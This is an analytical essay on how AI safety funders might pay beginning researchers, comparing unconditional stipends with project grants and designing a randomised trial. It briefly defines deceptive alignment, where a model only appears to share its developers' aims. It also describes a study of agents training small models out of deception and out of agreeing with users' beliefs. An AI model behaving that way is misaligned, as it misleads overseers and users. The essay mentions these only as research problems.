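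An applicant's promise has also become harder to judge. In *Mathematics of the Future* (2026), the MIT mathematicians Etingof and Gerovitch point out that AI models can now produce a decent mathematical result within an hour with little or no human help. They propose that departments rely less on papers and more on talks, discussion and oral examinations when they hire. Safety funders have the same problem with beginners' sample papers. If these papers no longer separate strong applicants from weak ones, choosing by promise becomes more like a lottery, and the pilots become a better guide to the average recipient.

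AI safety employers trust first-hand knowledge of a candidate more than the candidate's papers. The 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders whom MATS interviewed in late 2025 relied most on having worked with a candidate or on a recommendation from a trusted colleague who had. Fellows get such a reference from a mentor, while someone who spends a year alone on a stipend may finish without one. However, the interviewees often found three-month fellowship projects too short to show whether a person could work independently. Work on a longer stipend could show that if someone employers respect followed it.

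### Computing, mentors and models

Irish artists could buy much of what they needed for their work with their basic income. Their extra spending on their practice came to 39% of the payment in the first year. The same share of an $80,000 annual stipend would be $2,600 a month, much less than some AI safety fellowships provide for computing. MATS lets technical fellows spend up to $16,000 a month on computing, and fellows on its other tracks up to $8,000. Anthropic provides its fellows with about $15,000 of computing a month.

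Not every project needs that much, and researchers can sometimes get computing separately. *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026), from the AI company Thinking Machines, offers up to $50,000 in credits on Tinker, the company's service for training models, for safety research on models that anyone can download. However, applicants have to explain how they would use the credits. A researcher whose unconditional stipend covers rent may therefore still depend on project grants for experiments.

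Access to the most advanced models is a smaller obstacle than it may seem. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that many researchers feel they have to work in industry to study the latest models. But some employees of AI companies report having little more access than academics, and Anthropic's own fellows mainly use open models and publicly available services. One important exception is building safety measures into a commercial model without making it worse at, for example, coding. MATS's interviewees said that people can't learn this work outside the companies.

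Mentors are harder to replace. MATS fellows meet their mentors for at least an hour a week and also get help from research managers. The interviewees described a shortage of senior people who could supervise others, even at organisations with money to hire. Giving newcomers more stipends would not ease this shortage in the short term, and might worsen it if more of them asked the same few people for advice.

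Without resources such as computing power and mentorship, a stipend is less useful than the pilots suggest for a beginner who wants to run large experiments. The lack of these resources matters less to someone working on theory or policy, who may need little computing power but could still need a mentor.

### Finding out that an idea is wrong

Artists can see whether anyone comes to their shows. Audiences can be wrong, but an artist who wants to make something people enjoy has to take their response into account. How much feedback alignment researchers get depends on the kind of work they do. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* distinguishes empirical alignment research, which resembles normal science and can be evaluated fairly well, from other alignment research that may be much harder to judge.

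A beginner who invents a way to make a small model less deceptive can train the model and run a public test the same day. Another might study "deceptive alignment", in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims, and try to define it precisely enough for someone to build a reliable test. That work could go wrong for a year without any result showing the mistake. The first beginner could do well on a stipend with few contacts, but the second needs experienced critics.

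AI safety research has few outside critics. Much alignment research appears first on the forum LessWrong, where comments come quickly but mostly from one community. According to Transformer, some language researchers complain that newcomers to interpretability keep rediscovering existing methods because they don't engage with academic conferences and journals. Working at a university would not entirely solve this, because peer review in machine learning is slow and overworked reviewers sometimes have chatbots do their reviews.

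Funders may also share the field's blind spots. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has called the surge of interest in interpretability misguided and attributed it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. If Hendrycks is right, a project grant could push beginners towards a popular mistake, and a stipend would at least let them avoid it. So the lack of feedback is a reason not to leave beginners alone, but it doesn't follow that a funder should choose their topic.

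Safety research can also do harm, which art rarely does. Thinking Machines gives the example of skills that let a model find and repair flaws in software, because attackers could use the same skills to exploit unfixed flaws. Other work meant to make models safer could make them more capable and speed up the development of dangerous systems. A project funder can turn down such a plan or ask for precautions, but a funder that has paid an unconditional stipend can do neither. This makes stipends riskier than the pilots would suggest in a few areas of research, but it hardly matters for most beginners' projects.

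### A few results may carry most of the value

The Irish evaluators counted hours and finished works. That is reasonable if most works are about equally valuable, but the value of research may vary widely between projects. EA Funds expects most of its early-stage AI grants to achieve little or nothing, and an occasional big success to make up for the rest. This is an expectation rather than a measured result, and the benefits of safety research may never be measurable.

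When advertising its summer 2026 programme, MATS reported that its fellows had co-authored more than 150 papers with over 7,400 citations, an average of about 49 each. Their h-index of 37 means that 37 papers had at least 37 citations and the rest had no more than 37, so about three quarters of the papers were below the average. Citations are only a rough guide to usefulness, because some of the papers were new and had had little time to attract them, and a widely cited paper isn't necessarily useful.

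How much the average matters depends on how steeply value falls away from the best work. Suppose the number of papers worth more than some amount falls with that amount raised to the power *k*. If *k* is above 1, the best fraction *p* of papers then accounts for this share of the total value:

share = p^(1 − 1/k).

For citations in science, *k* is roughly 2 among highly cited papers. If that held for all papers, the top 1% would receive 10% of citations. Nobody knows *k* for the value of safety research, but if the value were more uneven, with *k* at 1.2, the top 1% of research would account for 46% of it.

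If 98 of 100 researchers each produced work worth 1 unit and the other two each produced work worth 100, the total would be 298 units. A stipend that led the 98 to produce 50% more would add 49 units, or 16%, and would look very successful if judged by the number of papers. A stipend that instead helped one of the 98 make a major discovery worth 100 units would add 99 units, or 33%, but the number of papers might not change.

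The pilots could therefore overstate or understate the value of a stipend, depending on whether freedom leads to more exceptional work. In *Dan Braun's Shortform*, Braun (2026) argues that jobs and funding in AI safety discourage ambitious research, and praises people who have taken risks on ideas that didn't work out. If Braun is right, a stipend would be most valuable to people whose ideas a grant panel would reject.

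A researcher who posts as Buck replied that ambition has downsides too. He thought interpretability research was probably bad for AI safety overall because of what its researchers could have done instead, and that its ambition probably made the research worse. He was still glad that people had attempted some ambitious work, such as that of the Alignment Research Center. The two disagree less about ambition in general than about which ambitious projects were worth attempting. An unconditional stipend leaves that judgement to the recipient, and it is a hard one for a beginner to make.

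### Whose benefit counts, and who is paying

Recipients' own wellbeing made up four fifths of the benefits the Irish government claimed for its pilot. Making a researcher happier without changing their work does not advance a safety funder's main aim, so a stipend looks worse for that funder than the Irish cost-benefit analysis suggests.

Wellbeing still matters as a means to more research. Many people in Spencer Greenberg's survey said that psychological difficulties had hurt their work, so relieving some of the strain could lead to more research. People also don't have to be poor to benefit. Nearly all the German recipients had jobs, and their mental health still improved. It is unknown how much research a funder gets from a given improvement in mental health, and a trial couldn't establish this by measuring only life satisfaction.

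A state can also make longer promises than many private donors. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (2026), Austin Chen asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose around 80% of their value or revenue within two years, and suspects that major safety donors have a lot of money tied up in AI. One commenter relayed a 10% estimate from the AI model Claude but would have guessed higher. A three-year stipend is less secure if it depends on a donor's future wealth than if the money is already set aside. This insecurity is worse for people who have left a permanent job than for students who can return to their courses.

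### When AI can do a beginner's work

Beginners often learn research by running experiments that someone else designed. AI agents now do much of this work, and can sometimes design the experiments too. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested agents on ten problems, including deception and the tendency to agree with whatever a user believes. For each problem, five agents spent up to 48 hours reading the literature, proposing ways to train a small model out of the behaviour, trying them and sharing the results.

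The researchers also paid 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety to spend up to eight hours proposing methods. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on each of the seven, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to surpass it. Starting from a human idea did not improve the agents' results.

An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a human researcher. Leaving out the cost of the chips used for training, the agents' work on one problem cost at most:

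5 agents × 48 hours × $4 = $960.

Eight hours of one researcher's time cost $1,200. An $80,000 stipend would pay for 20,000 hours of an agent's work.

Chen and colleagues warn that this was not a direct comparison between the humans and the agents, because the humans could not test and revise their ideas. The agents' score was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck inflated it somewhat. More importantly, the agents worked on problems that already had good tests, which are also the problems that give a beginner working alone the clearest feedback. An agent can therefore most easily do the projects that seem safest for a newcomer on a stipend, and the projects that still need people are harder to learn without a mentor.

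*What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (Africa, 2026) concludes that funders should stop paying mainly for people who can carry out well-specified experiments and instead fund researchers with good judgement about which questions matter and how to make them precise. In March, Africa predicted that AI would not replace much of this judgement within 18 months, and that mathematical and theoretical work would take 6 to 12 months longer to automate than experiments with AI models. About seven months later, OpenAI released more than 700 solutions to open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. Beginners therefore can't count on theory being automated later, and AI may also replace judgement sooner than Africa predicted.

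The people MATS interviewed also expected less demand for junior technical staff within two to five years. They had found that senior engineers got more out of AI tools because they could spot badly designed code, while juniors often accepted it and produced programs that someone later had to rewrite. Most of the technical organisations expected people who could create new lines of research to become more valuable within two years.

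All this lowers the immediate value of a beginner's output, which makes a stipend look worse than the artists' pilots suggest. But senior researchers were once beginners, and people can learn from a task even when a machine could do it faster. One young mathematician described how doing tedious calculations for an older student led to a first paper and a mentor for the whole PhD. A funder may have to pay for this kind of learning without expecting much from the work itself.

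AI progress also gives stipends one advantage over project grants. A researcher applying for a grant might plan six months of programming that an AI agent can do in a week by the time the money arrives. Someone on a stipend can move on to a harder question. A grant recipient can do so too if the funder is willing to renegotiate, but more detailed plans go out of date sooner.

### Staying in a field that AI is changing

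The Irish pilot suggests that money helps some people stay in their field. It is less clear that money would keep people who doubt their work will matter. Mathematics offers a parallel because AI has advanced quickly there. For *Early career researcher responses to AI in math*, Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026) surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs from nearly 60 institutions. About 70% said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. Almost all of them replied before OpenAI released its 700 solutions.

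The survey spread through mailing lists and word of mouth, so people worried about AI may have been more likely to answer. Those whose chance of staying fell may have become only slightly less likely to stay, and they may not have left. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* gives a more hopeful picture from around August. Its reporter spoke to more than 20 mathematicians, from new graduate students to prominent professors, and was surprised by how many were optimistic.

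Young scientists also change their plans when funding becomes less secure. *Before the Exodus?* reports a survey of 916 young biomedical researchers soon after major changes to American science funding in early 2025. Barely half thought they were likely to stay in academia, down 22 percentage points from six months earlier. The two surveys used different questions, so their percentages aren't comparable, but the results suggest different remedies. A stipend could directly help a biologist who fears losing a salary, but it would do less for the mathematician who told Brandenberger and colleagues that it was hard to do research when none of the individual work seemed likely to matter.

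Safety researchers can also lose motivation because they come to think their work is unnecessary. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* describes how Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit a job in AI safety because he thought current methods would be enough and saw "no point" in more speculative work. A stipend would not have restored his motivation, and if he was right, a funder should not have wanted to restore it.

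Money does matter for access to AI tools. Among the mathematicians who used paid AI subscriptions, 62% covered at least part of the cost themselves. One feared a divide between researchers who could afford the most powerful models and those who couldn't. Another worried that universities would spend $2,000 on AI instead of $40,000 a year on a postdoc. Safety funders now face a similar choice between supporting a beginner and paying for more AI agents.

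Rapid progress may also bring new people into AI safety. One of the mathematicians was considering the move if the risk of catastrophe became worrying enough and there seemed to be a way to help. A graduate student in that position has strong technical training and no large salary to give up, and so resembles the artists in the pilots much more than a senior programmer would.

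## How should a stipend be designed, and how could it be tested against project grants?

A graduate student in mathematics and a senior programmer would need very different stipends to try the same research. A funder has to decide how to handle such differences, how long to pay, what to ask for in return and what to offer besides money. The pilots and the studies of scientists give some guidance, but only a trial could show whether the resulting stipend works better than a project grant.

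### How much to pay

The Long-Term Future Fund used a rule of thumb of 70% of industry pay to size its grants. According to Bergal and colleagues, a fund manager estimated what the applicant would earn for similar work in the same place and compared 70% of that with the amount requested. If the two were far apart, the manager considered changing the grant, and was more willing to lower it than to raise it. Grants varied widely. Over six months, one person in Buenos Aires received $6,000 for full-time study and research, while another recipient got $65,000 to work through a curriculum and a project.

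Unless recipients have to give up their jobs, the discount doesn't deter people who mainly want the money. The fund generally expected recipients to work full-time on their projects. A funder that drops the full-time requirement loses most of this protection and has to rely on choosing recipients carefully.

The 30% discount can also exclude people the funder wants. Someone who would otherwise earn $50,000 gets $35,000, which also has to cover health insurance and perhaps a desk, because the fund provided neither. That person is likely to need savings to pay the rent, while someone whose pay drops from $200,000 to $140,000 is not. Fund managers sometimes made exceptions and offered people with badly paid alternatives as much as they would have earned elsewhere, or more. A funder could make this a rule by paying 70% of industry pay or the local cost of living, whichever is higher.

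With a flat stipend, like those in the artists' pilots, the funder would not have to guess salaries. But it would mostly attract people who would give up little income to take it, and some experienced engineers would not apply.

### How long to pay, and how to stop

Azoulay and colleagues found that Howard Hughes investigators and a comparison group produced similar numbers of highly cited papers for the first three years after the investigators were appointed. The investigators pulled ahead only after four or five years. Beginners work on smaller projects, but a funder that judges them after six months will mostly learn whether they chose a quick project.

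However, a beginner may discover within six months that research doesn't suit them. A funder with $3 million could pay 25 people $5,000 a month for two years. For the same money, it could pay 40 people for six months and then 20 of them for another eighteen. The second plan lets more people try research, but it brings back the pressure to choose safe projects, because half of them will lose their income at the first review. The funder could reduce this pressure by renewing people who tried something worthwhile and learned from it, even if it failed. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute's first review worked much like this.

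Ruling out renewal doesn't remove the pressure either. Azoulay and colleagues criticised the NIH's Pioneer Award because winners knew they would have to compete for ordinary grants when it ended.

Neither the pilots nor the studies of scientists tested how much notice recipients need before the money stops. Funders' response times suggest a minimum. Bergal and colleagues give a median of 29 days, and one applicant reported emailing twice in four months without a reply. In 2023 the fund put on hold about 40% of the grants it wanted to make because it was unsure of its income. Three months' notice would therefore be barely enough to find another grant, and the funder should set aside the whole stipend before offering it.

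A funder could also taper the payments. Instead of paying $5,000 a month for a year, it could pay $5,000 a month for ten months and $2,500 a month for the next four, for the same total of $60,000. The taper would suit a freelance programmer who can pick up work gradually, but not someone whose next job is full-time or who can't live on $2,500 a month. It would be better to let recipients choose between the two plans. Ireland's new scheme has a fixed three-year limit, so artists at least know from the start when the money will end.

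### Reports, mentors and computing

A stipend with no deliverables can still include conversations about the work. Manso's theory suggests that timely feedback helps people explore, and the Howard Hughes Medical Institute gave its investigators more detailed feedback than the NIH gave its grantees. But recipients will hide failures from anyone who decides on their next payment, so a funder could offer a call every two months with an adviser who has no say in renewal. It could separately pay recipients to fill in research surveys. A charity may also need a written statement of what the stipend is for, but the statement doesn't have to include a promised result.

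Mentors, workplaces and computing cost money that could pay for more stipends. Suppose they add $15,000 to a stipend of $60,000. With $300,000, the funder can support five people without the extras or four with them. If a plain stipend brings one extra person in ten into the field, the fuller package has to bring in one in eight to match it:

10% × ($75,000 ÷ $60,000) = 12.5%.

That seems achievable for beginners who want to run large experiments, given how highly MATS alumni rated their peers and mentors. It is less likely for someone who already has a university office and supervisor. The limit may be the number of good mentors. If so, a funder should offer mentors first to people who know nobody in the field.

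### The time that applications take

Suppose 250 people apply for 25 one-year stipends. If each spends ten working days on the application, together they spend 2,500 days, or ten working years, to win 25 years of funding. A one-day application would reduce the total to one working year.

Ten days is modest by academic standards. Pollitt, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *The costs and benefits of research grant funding peer review*, surveyed people who had applied to two British research councils. Lead applicants spent a median of 25 days on a proposal, and co-applicants spent 6. Counting the time of reviewers and panel members too, an application cost about £24,400, or 3% of the sum requested. Only 23% of applications succeeded, so the cost for each pound awarded was much higher:

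3% ÷ 0.23 ≈ 13%.

Applicants bore 89% of this cost. Only 9% of those sent the main applicant survey replied, and the most annoyed may have been the most likely to reply, but studies elsewhere also find that proposals take weeks. *Can't We Do Better?* (Schweiger, 2023) found that an energy research proposal in Austria took about 50 working days, or 300 for each one funded. *To Apply or Not to Apply* (von Hippel and von Hippel, 2015) found that lead applicants among American astronomers and psychologists spent an average of 116 hours on a proposal, and that those who spent longer were no more likely to win funding.

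Shorter forms don't necessarily save time. When Australia's main medical research funder streamlined its applications, the average time spent on each one rose from 34 to 38 working days. But applicants to a smaller Australian scheme spent about seven days on average on short proposals and heard back within six to eight weeks, according to *Streamlined research funding using short proposals and accelerated peer review*.

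Some AI safety funders, such as BlueDot and Coefficient Giving, already ask applicants for very little, so simplifying their applications would save newcomers far less time than it would save professors. More time could be saved in the competitive fellowships. If each of the 2,200 people who applied to MATS for summer 2026 spent two days applying, together they spent more than 17 working years competing for about 120 places.

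### What a proposal is good for

Some of the time spent on a proposal is research. In Pollitt and colleagues' survey, applicants said applying had helped at least somewhat to refine their thinking (80%) and to find new collaborators (85%). Fewer (61%) thought reviewers' comments had strengthened their ideas. But when asked about other benefits, nearly half of the 63 who commented wrote that there were none apart from the chance of money.

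*The important thing is not to win, it is to take part* (2019) reports stronger evidence from a Swiss funding programme. Scientists who entered the competition went on to publish more and work with a wider network, whether or not they won. Winning had no additional effect on their individual productivity. Applicants may have been more ambitious to begin with, so some of the gain may not come from applying. Still, a beginner could benefit from having to write down a question and a way to answer it.

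Funders also learn something about applicants from their proposals, but AI has made proposals less informative. Times Higher Education's *Research funders ‘flooded with AI-assisted applications’* (2026) reports that applications to twelve funders rose by an average of 57% between 2022 and 2025. Geraint Rees and James Wilsdon, who analysed the figures, warn of "quality compression", according to Times Higher Education's *New AI agents pose ‘existential threat’ to how grants are awarded*. If every proposal is fluent and competent, reviewers can't easily tell which applicants understand the problem.

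AI may also pull proposals towards familiar ideas. *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact* (Qian, Wen and colleagues, 2026) compared American proposals by the same researchers. Those with more AI-written text were closer to what the agency had funded the year before. At the NIH they were also about 4 percentage points more likely to succeed, while at the National Science Foundation there was no clear difference. These are correlations, and the success rates come from only two universities. But the findings give a funder looking for unusual ideas another reason not to rely on polished plans.

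An interview could keep much of what is useful in a proposal. Each applicant would write a page and then discuss it for half an hour. For 250 applicants, that is 125 hours of interviews, or about three weeks of one person's time. The funder would learn how applicants think when someone questions their plan, and applicants would get some feedback.

### Drawing lots above a quality line

In a partial lottery, reviewers decide which applications are good enough to fund, and the funder draws the winners at random from those. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) lists the British Academy, Germany's Volkswagen Foundation and New Zealand's Health Research Council among the funders that have used one. The paper's main objection to partial lotteries is that a weaker proposal can win while a clearly stronger one loses.

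How serious this is depends on how well reviewers can rank good applications. Reviewers often disagree: Wang (2026), in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, cites an analysis of 620 funded Australian grants, 59% of which would sometimes have missed out if different reviewers had scored them. But scores near the funding cutoff still contain some information. Wang examined 10,625 papers rejected by a leading machine-learning conference and compared ways to pick a few more for acceptance. Choosing those with the highest average scores led to more citations than a lottery did.

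Wang also tested a proxy for the "golden ticket", which lets one enthusiastic reviewer overrule the rest. Papers with one unusually enthusiastic reviewer did about as well on citations as papers drawn by lot. This is weak evidence against the idea that one reviewer can spot brilliant newcomers whom a panel would reject, although citations may miss the kind of brilliance that safety funders want. Wang's lottery also included weak papers, so average scores would probably help less in choosing among applications that have all passed a quality threshold.

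A sensible compromise is to fund the clearly outstanding applicants directly and choose among the others who pass by lottery. Britain's Natural Environment Research Council (NERC) does this in its Pushing the Frontiers scheme. NERC's *Analysis of the influence of the partial randomisation intervention* (2025) found that the lottery slightly narrowed the gaps in success rates by sex, ethnicity and disability, but partly by chance. On a more typical draw, the ethnicity gap would have been about 12 percentage points instead of 9. A lottery also can't correct bias in the earlier decisions about who enters it.

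The British Academy has used a partial lottery for its small research grants since 2022. Applications have risen by about 70%, and around 60% of applicants pass the quality threshold. According to the academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025), researchers of Asian heritage went from 11% to 17% of award holders. Their share of applicants rose just as much, from 13% to 19%, so the increase seems to have come mostly from a change in who applied. The academy has extended the trial to 2028 because it doesn't yet know how the research turned out.

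A lottery saves applicants time only if it comes before they do most of the work. A German foundation for higher education asked applicants for just 1,500 characters about their idea, then drew lots to choose which 500 of the 5,792 eligible applicants to invite to send full proposals. It funded 152. Luebber, Krach and colleagues (2025), in *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation*, estimate that the process cost €4.2 million in people's time, compared with €13.1 million if everyone who wanted to had submitted a full proposal.

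Applicants split almost evenly between this method and conventional review, but only about a quarter thought the lottery would lead to better projects. For a safety funder, drawing lots before any assessment would waste places on people with little chance of becoming researchers. A brief check of each applicant's work, followed by a lottery, would keep most of the saving.

### The proposed trial

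A partial lottery makes a trial easy to add, since the funder is already drawing names at random. Applicants who pass the quality line, and who agree in advance to accept any of the three offers, would go into a draw for:

- an unconditional stipend of $60,000 for a year
- a project grant of $60,000 for a year, with a plan, a budget and quarterly progress reports
- the same stipend, plus a mentor who meets them every week.

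All three groups would write the same one-page application. Those who draw a project grant would spend their first paid weeks agreeing on a full plan with the funder. If everyone had to write a full plan before the draw, the stipend groups would also benefit from planning, and the trial would understate the difference between the two kinds of support. The funder would also have to enforce the plans, because a project grant is effectively a stipend if every change of topic is approved without question. Some safety funders come close to doing this now.

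Applicants who pass the line but win nothing in the draw could form a fourth group, which is needed to test whether support helps at all. Comparing the three funded groups would show only which terms work better. The unfunded group would cost the funder little beyond payments for completing surveys. In Ireland, many artists refused to join the control group once they knew they had lost, which suggests making these payments generous and asking for consent before the draw.

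One objection to such trials is that they gamble with people's careers. Azoulay and colleagues reply that all funding systems do this, because reviewers judge imperfectly, and a trial at least shows which system works. This reply is convincing when reviewers can't tell which applicants are stronger. It would be less convincing if the funder already had good evidence that giving beginners with no contacts a stipend but no mentor leads to failure.

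Azoulay and colleagues also argue that fixing the measures of success in advance matters more than which measures the funder picks. This trial would need three:

- **Output.** Two years after the payments end, participants submit up to three pieces of work, including unpublished ones. Several reviewers score each piece without knowing its author's group, after staff remove names and acknowledgements.
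- **Persistence.** At the same point, staff record whether each person has spent at least half their working time on AI safety in the previous six months, with any employer or none. They check this against contracts, grants or public work where they can.
- **Wellbeing.** Participants complete standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety and life satisfaction before the draw, halfway through the year, at the end and two years later.

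Reviewers will recognise some of the work in such a small field, so they should be able to pass those pieces to another reviewer.

### How many people it would take

The funder should choose one main comparison and one main outcome before it starts, because with many comparisons some will look important by chance. Suppose it chooses persistence, and expects half of those on project grants to be in the field two years after the money ends. The number of people needed in each group is:

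n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)².

Here *p₁* and *p₂* are the two groups' retention rates. The 7.85 comes from two conventional choices. The funder accepts a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none (5% significance) and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real one of the expected size (80% power). For a rise from 50% to 65%:

n = 7.85 × (0.25 + 0.2275) ÷ 0.0225 ≈ 167.

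Smaller differences need far more people. The costs below cover only the $60,000 payments, before mentors, surveys and reviewers.

| Retention rises from 50% to | People in each group | Cost per group | Cost of three groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 167 | $10 million | $30 million |
| 60% | 385 | $23 million | $69 million |
| 56% | 1,083 | $65 million | $195 million |

The bottom row may be the most realistic. The Irish basic income raised the share of artists still working in the arts by 6 percentage points compared with no basic income, and the difference between two ways of paying people the same amount is probably smaller. A trial with 167 people in each group would therefore probably find no clear difference in persistence, although it could rule out a very large one.

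The same trial would be more informative about wellbeing. With 167 people in each group, it could detect a difference of about 0.31 standard deviations, the size of the mental health gain in Germany. It could detect a similar difference in average output scores. But it couldn't show whether freedom leads to more exceptional work. If 2 in 100 people on project grants made a major discovery, about three of the 167 would, and a count of six in the stipend group could easily be due to luck.

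No single funder of individuals in AI safety is currently large enough to run this trial. The smallest version needs 501 people, whereas Bergal and colleagues report that the Long-Term Future Fund made 327 grants in sixteen months. Its successor's starting budget would pay for only 16 of these stipends. Several funders would have to pool their applicants, or one would have to spread the trial over years, during which AI could change the work completely. However, if the funders would have supported 500 newcomers anyway, the trial adds only the cost of mentors, surveys and reviewers, not the full $30 million.

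### Cheaper ways to learn

A funder could start by testing one condition at a time among people it has already decided to support. For example, BlueDot could let half of its Career Transition grantees, chosen at random, skip the weekly updates. This would cost almost nothing and show within months whether the updates help people or distract them. But BlueDot has made too few of these grants to detect anything but large effects. It has made many more Rapid Grants, but those are worth only a few thousand dollars, which is unlikely to change anyone's career whatever the terms.

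EA Funds could also get evidence from past applicants by using the near-miss method on the Long-Term Future Fund's records. The fund's managers gave applications numerical ratings, and at the end of 2022 they raised the minimum rating for funding. They estimated that 28% of the grants they had made earlier that year would have been rejected under the new minimum.

Comparing these two groups would help show whether the grants kept people in the field, but the groups would be small. With 60 people in each, a study would have a good chance of detecting an effect only if it were very large, such as a rise in retention from 50% to 74%. The job market also changed between the two years, and managers may have become stricter in their ratings. The study would need to trace rejected applicants, many of whom never agreed to take part in research and may not want a funder to look them up.

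Researchers can use records of this kind to compare a grant with no grant, but not a stipend with a project grant, because the fund chose the terms to suit each person. Funders could make their records more useful by keeping every application score, asking all applicants for permission to contact them later, and drawing lots when they can't decide between two applicants.
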